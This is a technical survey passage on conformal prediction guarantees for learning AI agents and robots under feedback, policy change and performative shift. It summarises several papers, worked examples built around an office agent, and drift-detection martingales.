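Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. They define it in three steps:

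1. The past cases are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Those cases determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome depends on it in the same way as before.

Their main application is protein design. An engineer measures how brightly some proteins glow, trains a model on the measurements, and uses the model to propose a brighter protein. The choice of the new protein depends on the earlier measurements, but the relationship between a protein and its brightness stays the same. For the office agent, the input is a request and the action taken, and the outcome is whether the action worked.

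The repair again imagines a pile of cases and asks which one is the new one. If case $i$ had been the new one, the engineer would have trained the model on all the others, including the case that is really new. So the weight of case $i$ has to use the policy that this other training set would have produced:

$$w_i \propto \frac{\tilde p_{D_i}(X_i)}{p(X_i)}, \qquad D_i = \text{all the cases except } i.$$

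Here $p$ is the original distribution of inputs and $\tilde p_{D_i}$ is the one that results from training on $D_i$. The new case's outcome is still unknown, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation for each possible outcome. With these weights, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ if the training method ignores the order of the data and never leads to inputs that the original distribution could not have produced.

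In general, this means training a separate model for each case and each possible outcome. Some simple models allow a shortcut, but language models don't. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that, with enough data, the problem can be avoided by using separate data for training and calibration. If the company fine-tunes on 500 runs and keeps another 99 for calibration, the new policy doesn't depend on the 99, so ordinary likelihood-ratio weights are valid again.

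They tested both approaches on proteins whose properties other researchers had already measured. In the first test, with between 96 and 384 training proteins and a target of 90 percent, coverage for proteins designed to glow blue was at most 92.4 percent. When the training set was small and the design procedure strongly favoured high predictions, many intervals covered the entire range of possible brightness. The second test used split data and proteins from a virus's outer shell. Coverage was very close to 90 percent at every setting, but at the most aggressive setting more than 17 percent of the designed proteins received an infinite prediction set, in which case an agent would have to ask a person.

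Ignoring the dependence did little harm in the first test. Ordinary weights often gave wider intervals than necessary, and the difference shrank when any one case had less influence on the trained model. A company that fine-tunes on thousands of runs might therefore find ordinary weights adequate, though without a guarantee.

### A guarantee for any data distribution

Most agents that learn do so repeatedly. The agent acts, learns from the result and acts again, so each case depends on all the earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* covers this situation with a very general theorem. Let $f$ be the joint probability density of the whole sequence of cases. If we know which $n+1$ cases are in the pile but not their order, the probability that case $i$ came last is

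$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_i} f(g)}{\sum_{g \in G} f(g)},$$

where $G$ is the set of all orderings of the pile and $G_i$ contains only those that put case $i$ last. The theorem states that if these probabilities serve as the weights, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ whatever $f$ is. Exchangeable data are the special case in which all orderings are equally probable, so every weight is $1/(n+1)$.

Suppose the agent flips a coin to choose between editing and replacing until a replacement fails, then only edits. The pile holds an edit, a successful replacement and a failed replacement. The successful replacement must have come before the failed one, which leaves three possible orderings. If the edit came first or second, the agent flipped the coin three times, so each of those orderings has a relative probability of 1/8. If the edit came last, the agent flipped it only twice, so that ordering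 has a relative probability of 1/4. Each action's weight is the probability that it came last, which is 1/2 for the edit, 1/2 for the failed replacement and 0 for the successful one. Under exchangeability, each weight would be 1/3.

The theorem is less widely usable than its title suggests, because applying it requires knowing $f$ for every ordering. Someone who knew $f$ completely would also know how probable each answer was and would not need conformal prediction. The theorem becomes useful when the unknown parts of $f$ cancel, as they do for a learning agent. In that case, $f$ is the product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the agent chose each input given its history, and the probability of each outcome given the input. The second kind is the same in every ordering, so it cancels and leaves only the probabilities of the agent's choices. Whoever runs the agent can compute these,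 but they also need them for histories that never happened, which means working out what the agent would have learned, and then done, if the same cases had arrived in another order.

The other obstacle is the number of orderings, which is about $10^{158}$ for 100 cases. If the first 99 cases are independent draws and the agent then makes ten choices, many orderings are equivalent, but about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ terms remain. The paper's practical approximation keeps only the probabilities of the agent's last few choices. Keeping the last three leaves about 1.3 million terms. The result is no longer exact, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its coverage.

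The approximation worked well in the experiments. In one test, a model designed proteins over five rounds, learning from each result before choosing the next. Keeping two choices held coverage above the target in every round, while ordinary conformal prediction and Fannjiang and colleagues' one-step method fell below it in some rounds. With a neural network and ten rounds, keeping three or four choices was enough. In a third test, a model chose which data to have labelled next, always favouring cases it was unsure about. Keeping three choices held coverage at the target for 70 steps on four datasets, while the alternatives lost coverage.

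Some of the neural network's intervals were infinitely wide because the model had proposed proteins too different from its training data. In a further experiment, limiting how far the model could shift its choices kept the intervals finite without losing coverage. This suggests using the calibration data to decide how far the agent may change.

### Choosing the version that looks best

Tuning a prompt on the calibration requests breaks the guarantee, and so does choosing between finished versions by their prediction sets. Suppose the company computes valid sets for 20 candidate prompts and deploys the prompt with the smallest sets because it will ask the fewest questions. This favours prompts whose threshold happened to be too low, so the chosen version's coverage can be below 90 percent.

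The same happens with error rates. If all 20 prompts have a true error rate of 10 percent and the company tests each on a separate set of 100 requests, the lowest measured error rate will be about 5 percent on average.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control* that when prediction sets are used to select a policy, the guarantee no longer holds, because the selection adds a dependence that the earlier theorems don't account for. This undercuts some advice in the protein paper, where Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing prediction sets across several design settings and choosing a setting with an acceptable balance of brightness and uncertainty. The company could choose a version first and then collect fresh calibration runs for it, but that would mean running a version it doesn't yet know to be safe.

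### A cap on how far the new policy may move

Conformal policy control makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. We can illustrate its steps with the two ways of moving a call and a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$ of 10 percent.

**The method starts from a safe policy.** It assumes that the old policy's true failure rate is at most $\alpha$. This is plausible here because the old version failed in 7 of 100 runs. If the company wanted a failure rate of at most 1 percent, the old version would not qualify. A policy that always asks a person would qualify, but it would provide no evidence about what happens when the agent acts.

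**Cap the likelihood ratio.** For a cap $\beta$, the constrained policy is

$$\pi_1^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_1(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

The office agent follows the new policy with a cap of 3 or more and the old policy with a cap of 0.5 or less. Caps in between give a mixture of the two. An action that the old policy never took has $\pi_0 = 0$, so it gets zero probability under any cap. The agent could therefore never start using the new invoicing tool this way.

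**Calibrate the cap.** For each cap, the company weights its recorded runs by the ratio of the constrained policy to the old one. It also adds an imaginary next run that has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss $B$, and requires

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha.$$

| Cap | Share of replacements | Weighted failure rate | With the imaginary run |
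|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (old policy) | 20% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 33% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| 3 (new policy) | 60% | 11.0% | 13.6% |

The search starts at the smallest cap and stops at the first one that fails the test. This order matters because the risk may rise and fall as the cap grows, and a large cap could pass by luck after smaller ones had failed. Here the largest cap that passes is about 1.05, which lets the agent replace events about 34 percent of the time.

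The agent can sample from the constrained policy by rejection. When a request arrives, it drafts an action from the new policy and keeps the draft with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_1)$. It keeps every edit but only 35 percent of the replacements, and drafts again after each rejection. The actions it takes follow the constrained policy exactly. The company can change the tolerated failure rate later without retraining either version, in exchange for more discarded drafts.

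Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much, in relative terms, the calibrated cap changes on average when one data point replaces another. With a target of 10 percent, losses between 0 and 1 and an average change of 5 percent, the bound is 14.5 percent. The cap can be quite sensitive when failures are few. If one of the office agent's 17 successful replacements had failed, the largest passing cap would have dropped from 1.05 to 0.69.

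The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of learning, these again require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

### Medical answers, data selection and molecule design

The first experiment in "Conformal Policy Control" tests a related extension of conformal risk control to losses that can both rise and fall, and it doesn't involve a policy change. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered about 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o had broken the answers into separate claims. The method dropped every claim whose confidence score fell below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share, because it may remove a true claim and keep a false one.

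Prinster and colleagues tried 20 targets for the share of false claims, between 0.5 and 10 percent, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The average share never exceeded the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two existing alternatives. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also labeled which claims were true, by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those labels.

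The second experiment did control a policy. A model started with 48 records from one of three datasets (robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise or medical spending) and chose ten more to learn from, favouring those whose predictions were least certain. Prinster and colleagues had marked some records as off limits, mostly ones with unusual combinations of features, so favouring uncertain records led the model towards them. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the capped policy kept violations at the target while the model's predictions improved. In some cases they improved more than under the uncapped policy.

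For molecule design, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial scoring function rated them. The function imitates problems such as improving an antibody. It rejects sequences that break certain rules, just as a laboratory can't produce every protein. The model learned from the scores after each round. Without a cap, the share of rejected sequences quickly rose to over 80 percent. With a cap, the share stayed under control, and the model still found better sequences. The best results came from caps above 60 percent and were slightly better than with no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A laboratory may be able to accept that many failed candidates, but the owner of an office agent could not accept a failure rate close to that.

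These results support the method for decisions that the system can easily draft, inspect and discard. None of the experiments involved an agent that calls tools and sees their results before choosing its next action.

### Ten actions, each three times as probable

For such an agent, the weight belongs to the whole run. Let $h_k$ be everything that the agent has seen before step $k$, $a_k$ its action and $o_k$ what the tool returns. The probability of a run is

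$$P_\pi(\text{run}) = p(x) \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, e(o_k \mid h_k, a_k),$$

where $e$ describes how the tools respond. If the requests and the tools stay the same, $p$ and $e$ cancel, and the likelihood ratio of the run is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_1(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

If each of a run's ten actions is three times as probable under the new policy as under the old one, the run is weighted by a ratio of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The company would need more than half a million calibration runs with an average weight of 1 to give that run a finite threshold at a 10 percent target error rate.

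A run of ten replacements is extreme. If each run consists of ten independent choices between editing and replacing, with the same probabilities as before, it happens 0.6 percent of the time under the new policy. A typical run has six replacements and four edits, which gives a ratio of $3^6 \times 0.5^4$, or about 46. With 99 calibration runs of average weight 1, the threshold is finite only if the ratio is at most 11, so the agent would ask a person about typical runs too.

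The drop in effective sample size is just as severe. Under the old policy, the average squared weight of a single choice is $0.8 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 3^2 = 2$, so each step halves the effective sample size. After ten steps, it is 1,024 times smaller, and the company would need about 101,000 recorded runs to match 99 equally weighted runs.

Policy control has the same problem, but the result is a limit on how much the agent can change instead of a useless threshold. Even if none of the 99 calibration runs had failed, the imaginary next run could have a weight of at most 11. If the ratio of new to old action probability is the same at every step, each action in a ten-step run can become at most 27 percent more probable. In a fifty-step run, the limit is 5 percent, which would leave the agent almost unchanged.

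Rejection sampling is also harder on long runs. The molecule designer could discard a complete sequence, but the office agent can't discard a run after it has emailed the auditors. It would have to rehearse the run in a copy of its environment, which might not respond as the real one does, or accept or reject each action before taking it. If it caps the ratio at each step, the allowed ratios multiply in the same way.

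The method is more practical for narrow changes. If fine-tuning changed only how the agent moves calls, and a run contains one such step, the ratio for the run is at most 3, however long the run is. A new prompt or language model usually changes every step a little, and ten ratios of 1.3 multiply to about 14.

### Hidden probabilities and a stationary world

Prinster and colleagues assume that the probabilities under each policy can be computed. This is reasonable for a developer who runs both versions of the model, but a company that rents a model may see only its text. Even word probabilities may not be enough, because the probability of an action is the sum over all the ways the agent can describe it and all the chains of reasoning that can lead to it.

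The company could instead estimate the probabilities by asking each version the same question many times. With 100 samples from each version, the estimated ratio for a replacement (0.6 to 0.2) has a typical error of about 22 percent. Over ten such steps, the errors compound to a factor of about 2. Prinster and colleagues note that the exact guarantee no longer holds when the ratios are estimated. The company also needs access to the old model, which its provider may have retired.

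The cancellation depends on a stationary environment, in which the same kinds of request keep arriving and the tools keep responding in the same way. The revised calendar tool violates this assumption, and neither weights based on the agent's probabilities nor weights based on the requests can correct for it. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the requests may require recalibration. The assumption also fails if the new policy changes how people behave, for instance if colleagues stop accepting the agent's invitations after repeated meeting cancellations.

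## Can the guarantee hold when users and environments react to the agent?

If colleagues stop accepting the agent's invitations because of how it behaves, the agent's behavior has changed the data. This is called performative shift, and it can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act instead of describing one. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If a navigation system tells thousands of drivers leaving a concert that a side road is fastest, they fill the road and the prediction becomes false.

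The office agent's threshold can have a similar effect. If the agent seldom asks for help, employees may decide it is reliable, give it harder tasks and check its work less. If it asks constantly, they may give it only simple tasks. Kehrenberg and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with settings $\theta$. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes this distribution is the same for every $\theta$. Weights based on the agent's policy work in a fixed environment but don't help here, because the company can compute how probable an action is under each policy but not how a colleague will respond to it.

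### Recalibrating on a moving target

Suppose the company calibrates the agent on tasks from before the launch and gets a threshold of 0.60. Employees find that the agent rarely asks, so they give it harder tasks, which would need a threshold of 0.90 for 90 percent coverage. The company recalibrates, the agent asks more often, and the employees go back to easier tasks. Assume that the required threshold is $1.2 - 0.5q$ when the deployed threshold is $q$, that the scores are spread evenly from zero upwards, and that there is no sampling error.

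| Deployment | Threshold in use | Threshold these tasks require | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 88% |

Each threshold was right for the tasks the company had just seen but wrong for the ones that followed. The error halves each time, so the threshold approaches 0.80. At that value, the incoming tasks require the threshold already in use.

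With a stronger reaction, recalibration increases the threshold's error. If the required threshold falls by 1.5 for each unit that the deployed one rises, an error of 0.02 grows in size to 0.03 and then 0.045. The company can fix this by moving only halfway to each new threshold. Each error is then $0.5 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$ times the last one, so the threshold settles.

Halfway steps work because the employees' reaction counteracts the change, but reduced checking can reinforce it. Much of the company's calibration data may come from employees' corrections. If employees stop checking half of the agent's actions and the log counts unchecked actions as correct, a true error rate of 10 percent appears as 5 percent. Recalibrating on this log lowers the threshold, so the agent asks less often, and employees may then check even less. If this reaction is strong enough, smaller steps slow the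 cycle but don't stop it.

Employees who check less may also choose carelessly when the agent asks, and coverage then no longer ensures success.

### Carrying coverage to the stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, look for coverage once the predictor is performatively stable. A predictor $f^*$ is performatively stable if it is the best predictor for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. They study this case because companies retrain deployed systems until they stabilize.

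The strength of the reaction is the sensitivity $L$. A distribution map is $L$-sensitive if, for any two predictors $f$ and $g$,

$$d_{TV}(D(f), D(g)) \le L \cdot d(f,g),$$

where $d(f,g)$ is a distance between the predictors. Suppose retraining has produced a predictor $\hat f$ within $\varepsilon$ of the stable one. The company deploys $\hat f$, collects a fresh calibration set and computes the threshold as usual. The theorem states that coverage at the stable point is then at least

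$$1 - \alpha - L\varepsilon.$$

The rank argument gives the usual coverage on the tasks that follow the deployment of $\hat f$. By the total variation bound, coverage on the tasks that would follow $f^*$ is lower by at most $L\varepsilon$. With a sensitivity of $L = 0.5$ and a distance of $\varepsilon = 0.04$, guaranteed coverage falls from 90 percent to 88 percent.

A stable point may still perform poorly. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish it from the performatively optimal point, where the model's loss on the data it produces is as low as possible. An office agent could settle at 90 percent coverage with employees giving it tasks it handles badly, even though another threshold would have led to easier tasks and fewer mistakes. The optimal point is harder to find because the company would have to learn how users react to every version it might deploy.

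The value of $L$ also depends on the units of $d(f,g)$. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that lends to everyone above a credit score. If a loan changes the probability of repayment by $\lambda$, and the density of applicants is at most $B$ at any score, then $L = \lambda B$. Rescaling the scores from 0–1 to 0–100 divides $B$, and therefore $L$, by 100, although no borrower behaves differently. A value of 1 is a meaningful boundary only when the prediction and the outcome share a scale, as in the paper's proofs, where both are probabilities. For an agent's threshold, it is more useful to measure how far the required threshold moves when the deployed one moves by one unit.

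### Four times the data, or a hundred

Feedback makes the stable point harder to estimate. Take a yes-or-no outcome that occurs with probability $a + L\theta$ when the model predicts probability $\theta$. Retraining settles where $\theta = a + L\theta$, so the stable prediction is

$$\theta^* = \frac{a}{1-L}.$$

An error of 1 percentage point in $a$ becomes an error of 2 points in $\theta^*$ at $L = 0.5$ and 10 points at $L = 0.9$. Halving a statistical error takes about four times as much data, so the data needed for a given accuracy in $\theta^*$ grow as $1/(1-L)^2$. Compared with $L = 0$, that is 4 times as much data at $L = 0.5$ and 100 times as much at $L = 0.9$.

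Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, in the worst case, no method that returns informative prediction sets can avoid this growth, up to logarithmic factors. Their best method retrains for some rounds to get near the stable point, averages the predictors from further rounds to reduce noise, then calibrates on a fresh sample. It matches the rate if the training loss is smooth, strongly convex and well enough conditioned. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't meet the convexity condition. Their more general method may need $1/(1-L)^3$ times as much data, which is 8 and 1,000 times as much in the two examples.

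They also ran simulations with $L$ between 0 and 0.7 and counted the observations needed to bring miscoverage within 2 points of the target. A fitted line gives about 200 observations without feedback, 525 at $L = 0.5$ and 1,290 at 0.7. These increases, 2.6 and 6.3 times, are smaller than the 4 and 11 times given by the formula because part of the requirement doesn't depend on feedback. A company can use the formula as a guide to how the requirement grows, but not as an exact multiplier.

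The credit-scoring experiment used real financial records from a public dataset, "Give Me Some Credit", and simulated applicants who changed their features in response to the model. With calibration on the original records, coverage fell well below the 90 percent target as the manipulation grew stronger, while the method that retrained and recalibrated stayed close to it. The prediction intervals also became much wider at high levels of manipulation. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since the baseline was neither trained nor calibrated on manipulated records. A baseline that kept the original model but recalibrated on current applicants would have shown how much of the gain came from retraining.

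### Two environments that look the same

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that for sensitivity $L \ge 1$, no method with a fixed amount of data can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and informative sets in every environment of that sensitivity. Their proof compares two environments that are nearly identical at any moment but settle at opposite ends.

Suppose the office agent forecasts whether a team will finish a project on time, and the forecast influences the team. In the first environment, the true probability of finishing on time is 1 percentage point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99 percent. In the second, it is 1 point below, down to a minimum of 1 percent. After a forecast of 70 percent, the team finishes on time with probability 71 percent in the first environment and 69 percent in the second. Each retraining moves the forecast by 1 point, so it rises to 99 percent in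 the first environment and falls to 1 percent in the second.

A set with 90 percent coverage must contain "on time" at the first stable point and "late" at the second. A set with both answers is valid at either point but useless. To give a single answer, the agent has to know which environment it is in, and distinguishing 71 from 69 percent takes several thousand projects. Someone who knows how much data the agent will have can make the gap so small, on the order of one divided by the number of observations, that no sequence of forecasts lets the agent reliably tell the environments apart.

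Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated this pair of environments at $L = 1$. With 5,000 or more observations, their procedure returned both answers more than 99.7 percent of the time, so an agent following the ask-for-help rule would have asked a person almost every time.

The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on knowing that $L$ may be 1 or more. It doesn't show that conformal prediction fails in every environment with strong feedback. An $L$-sensitive environment reacts by at most $L$, so the class for $L = 1$ includes environments that don't react at all, where the ordinary method works. The direction of the reaction also matters. If a team relaxes after a good forecast, so that each extra point in the forecast lowers its chance of finishing by 1.5 points, the sensitivity is 1.5, but halfway steps still bring the forecast to a stable point.

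The guarantee it excludes also concerns the stable point, which may take many retrainings to reach. If the gap is $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of observations, a forecast that starts at 50 percent needs about $n$ retrainings to reach 0 or 100 percent. Each retraining barely changes the teams' behaviour, so a freshly calibrated set remains almost valid for the next batch of projects, though at a forecast of 50 percent it would have to contain both answers. It is therefore easier for a company to get coverage for next month's tasks than at the stable point.

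### Starting from a threshold that is safe

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, require every version on the way to the final one to be safe. As in conformal risk control, raising a setting $\lambda$ makes the output more cautious and never increases the loss. The company starts at a setting with no loss. For the office agent, this could be a setting at which the prediction set contains every option, including "none of these", and the agent always asks.

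The company then collects labelled tasks under the current setting $\lambda_{t-1}$ and moves to the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\hat R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda) \le \alpha.$$

The first term is the average loss that $\lambda$ would have had on those tasks, and $c$ allows for sampling error. The last term allows for the reaction that changing $\lambda$ will cause. This term is valid if $\tau$ exceeds the true sensitivity, which is how much the distribution of losses shifts per unit change in $\lambda$. Li and colleagues measure that shift by Wasserstein distance. The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to be worthwhile.

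With a target of 10 percent, a sampling allowance of 2 points and $\tau = 0.5$, the first step can be at most $(0.10 - 0.02)/0.5$, or 0.16, even if the agent would have made no mistakes on the collected tasks. The company then observes how employees react before taking another step.

Li and colleagues guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that the risk stays at or below the target in every deployment and that the final risk is not far below it. The guarantee doesn't require a sensitivity below 1, because the method takes smaller steps when reactions are stronger. The method also avoids the impossibility result because it looks for a setting whose loss is acceptable after people react to it, rather than a predictor that retraining would leave unchanged.

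The small steps require a lot of labelled data. Suppose the company wants 90 percent confidence over up to 50 deployments. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the bounds that Li and colleagues suggest, a sampling allowance of 2 points requires about 8,600 labelled tasks in each deployment. Tighter bounds would reduce this number when mistakes are rare.

Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling a risk does not always give coverage for prediction sets. It does if the loss is 1 when the set omits the correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is one of the losses Li and colleagues describe.

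### Safety margins that change the traffic

Robot planners face the same circular problem in a form that is easier to measure. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path, and the nonconformity score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during the trip. The car adds the threshold, as a safety margin, to the minimum distance it keeps from the pedestrian. But changing the margin changes how the car drives and therefore how the pedestrian walks, which changes the prediction errors the margin has to cover.

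Their method starts with a margin $r_0$ that is known to be safe. After each batch of trips, it computes the calibrated threshold $q_j$ for the current plan. The next margin must then satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|,$$

where $\kappa$ is the most that the score can change per metre of change in the margin. It combines how strongly the margin changes the car's plan with how strongly the plan changes the pedestrian's path. When $q_j$ is below the current margin, the smallest solution is

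$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

In a simulation with six quadcopters, one of them controlled by the method, the starting margin was 8 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The first calibrated threshold was 1.31 metres. Using that as the next margin would have ignored how the other quadcopters would react, so the method set the margin to $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6$, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the margin was about 1 metre.

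If the reaction bound is right and a suitable plan exists, the next plan is guaranteed, before anyone runs it, to be safe with at least the target probability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used a target of 90 percent, with 95 percent confidence for each update separately. Over 20 updates, the allowed 5 percent failure probabilities add up to 100 percent, so a company that wanted every update to be safe would need stricter settings.

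The car experiment shows why the extra margin matters. With 1,000 simulated trips per update, the full method kept coverage at the target while its margin shrank to about 0.78. In a version that recalibrated after each batch but made no allowance for the next reaction, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early updates and recovered only once the margin stabilized. When the car keeps far away, the simulated pedestrian hardly reacts and the prediction errors are small. Those small errors lead to a small margin, which lets the car drive closer, and the pedestrian swerves. An office agent that asks about everything could also produce misleading calibration data if employees respond by giving it only simple tasks.

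The quadcopter experiment provides less evidence about safety because all four methods avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to how they had trained the other quadcopters, which already avoided collisions and hardly reacted to changes. Their proof that the margin converges requires $\kappa$ below 1/3, but the margin also settled when $\kappa$ was 0.6, so this condition is evidently not necessary.

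### Recalibrating until nothing changes

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) presents a method that recalibrates repeatedly and gives a safety guarantee only for the point where the process settles. In each round, it deploys a margin, records how the other vehicles behave, computes a new margin and moves most of the way towards it. One constant limits how much the margin changes when behaviour changes, and another limits how much behaviour changes when the margin changes. If their product is below 1, each round brings any two starting points closer together, so the process converges to a single distribution of behaviour.

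They compared this with calibrating once, in simulations where vehicles had to cross paths without colliding. Both approaches used 1,000 calibration runs in total. In the first test only one vehicle used conformal prediction, and in the second all three did.

| Test and allowed miss rate | Method | Actual miss rate | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% | Calibrate once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
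| | Recalibrate | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrate and retrain | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, 10% | Calibrate once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Recalibrate | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrate and retrain | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A miss here means another vehicle was outside its predicted region. Calibrating only once made the regions far too large with two vehicles, which led to deadlocks, and far too small with three. A developer therefore could not have corrected for the reaction by always adding or always removing a safety factor.

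With three vehicles, recalibration ended after four rounds because the margin was barely changing. When Binny and Dixit let it run longer without retraining the predictor, the margins started to change again, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. The convergence condition rules out such instability, so it can't have held in that test. A company that stops recalibrating its agent after two similar thresholds could also wrongly assume that the threshold has settled.

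### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the enlarged-margin method to teams of robots with no central computer. Robots on the same mission influence each other, so the mission is the unit of calibration, just as the run was for a single agent with many steps. The designer decides how many robots in each class may exceed their margin. If one robot in five may exceed it, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' scores.

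So 100 missions with five robots each provide 100 calibration scores for that class, not 500. Reaching 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence requires at least 29 missions. With $n$ missions, the chance that all the scores fall below the required level is $0.9^n$, which first drops under 5 percent at $n = 29$.

The robots compute the threshold by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If they stop before the calculation converges, they use an upper bound, which makes them more cautious. Each class of robot then gets a new margin large enough to cover both its threshold and the reaction to changes in all the classes' margins. If no set of margins meets these conditions, the team returns to its original conservative margins. Cherenson and Panagou demonstrate the method on carrying a shared load, moving in formation around obstacles and tracking a target.

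The same construction could apply to several software agents working on one request, with each request treated as a mission. But missions must be independent draws from one distribution, and agents with a shared memory would violate that requirement.

### What a software agent would have to supply

A software company can easily supply a safe starting point, because its agent can begin by asking about everything. A limit on reactions is much harder to supply. The planning methods need one that holds for every mission separately, except in cases with probability zero. Such a limit is plausible for a pedestrian, whose path bends a little when the car's path does. But an employee who decides to let the agent run the payroll changes the task completely, and the score may jump from 0.1 to 0.9. The full range of the score may be the only limit that is sure to hold for each run, and then the enlarged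 margin rules nothing out.

Limits on how far the whole distribution of tasks can move suit software better than limits on how much each task can change. If lowering the threshold by 0.05 changes 1 percent of the tasks, the distribution moves by at most 0.01, however large each change is. Mahrous and Di Pietro assume a limit of this kind, as do Li and colleagues.

The company would still have to estimate the sensitivity, and Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest pilot deployments for this. The company could give randomly chosen departments thresholds that differ by 0.1, wait for employees to adjust, label 1,000 tasks from each group and compare how often the correct action's score exceeds a fixed cut-off. At a rate near 10 percent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if the tasks are independent. Dividing by 0.1 gives a standard error of 0.13 for the estimated sensitivity.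 The real error is larger because employees in the same department copy each other's habits. The estimate would also cover only one pair of thresholds, while the theorems require a limit on the sensitivity across the whole range that the company might use.

Someone other than the agent's users should label these tasks, or at least a random sample of them. Otherwise, the agent would appear to improve if users checked its work less.

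People also remember earlier deployments, but in the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. An employee whose agent once emailed a contract to the wrong firm may keep checking its work long after the company has raised the threshold. The same threshold can then lead to different tasks in June and in December, so it has no single distribution $D(\theta)$. Researchers have studied versions of the theory with memory, but the guarantees above don't cover them.

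Some reactions will be deliberate. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's model of people who alter their features to get a better decision, the sensitivity is inversely proportional to the cost of altering those features. A borrower has to change payment habits for months to look more creditworthy, but a supplier who discovers which invoice wording the office agent approves without asking can use it on every invoice with almost no effort.

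## Can a failing guarantee be detected and corrected during deployment?

A company may be unable to limit in advance how much its users, tools and tasks will change, but it can still monitor the agent's results. It can run a test that raises an alarm when tasks stop looking exchangeable, or adjust the threshold after every mistake. Both approaches require knowing the correct action for at least some deployed tasks, which is hardest to learn when the agent has acted without asking.

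### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale turns a stream of scores into a series of bets. A martingale is a fair game, in which a player's expected wealth after the next round equals their current wealth. Each time the company learns the correct action for a new task, it computes the action's score and a p-value. The p-value is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. A score higher than all 99 earlier ones gets a p-value of at most 0.01. If the tasks are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and earlier p-values don't help to predict it.

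A bettor starts with a stake of 1. Before each task, the bettor chooses a payoff that would average 1 if the p-value were uniform. Someone who suspects that scores have risen could choose

$$h(p) = 1.5 - p,$$

which multiplies the wealth by 1.45 after a p-value of 0.05 and by 0.55 after one of 0.95. If exchangeability holds, no strategy gains on average. Let $M_t$ be the wealth after $t$ tasks. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that

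$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c},$$

so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 times the stake is at most 1 percent. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. The game is fair, so the expected wealth can't exceed 1, but a chance above 1 percent of holding 100 would already push it over 1.

The betting test suits monitoring because its limit on the chance of a false alarm covers all the checks together, so a company can check after every task for as long as it likes. If the company instead ran an ordinary test at the 1 percent level every week, it would have a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm in two years, assuming the tests were independent.

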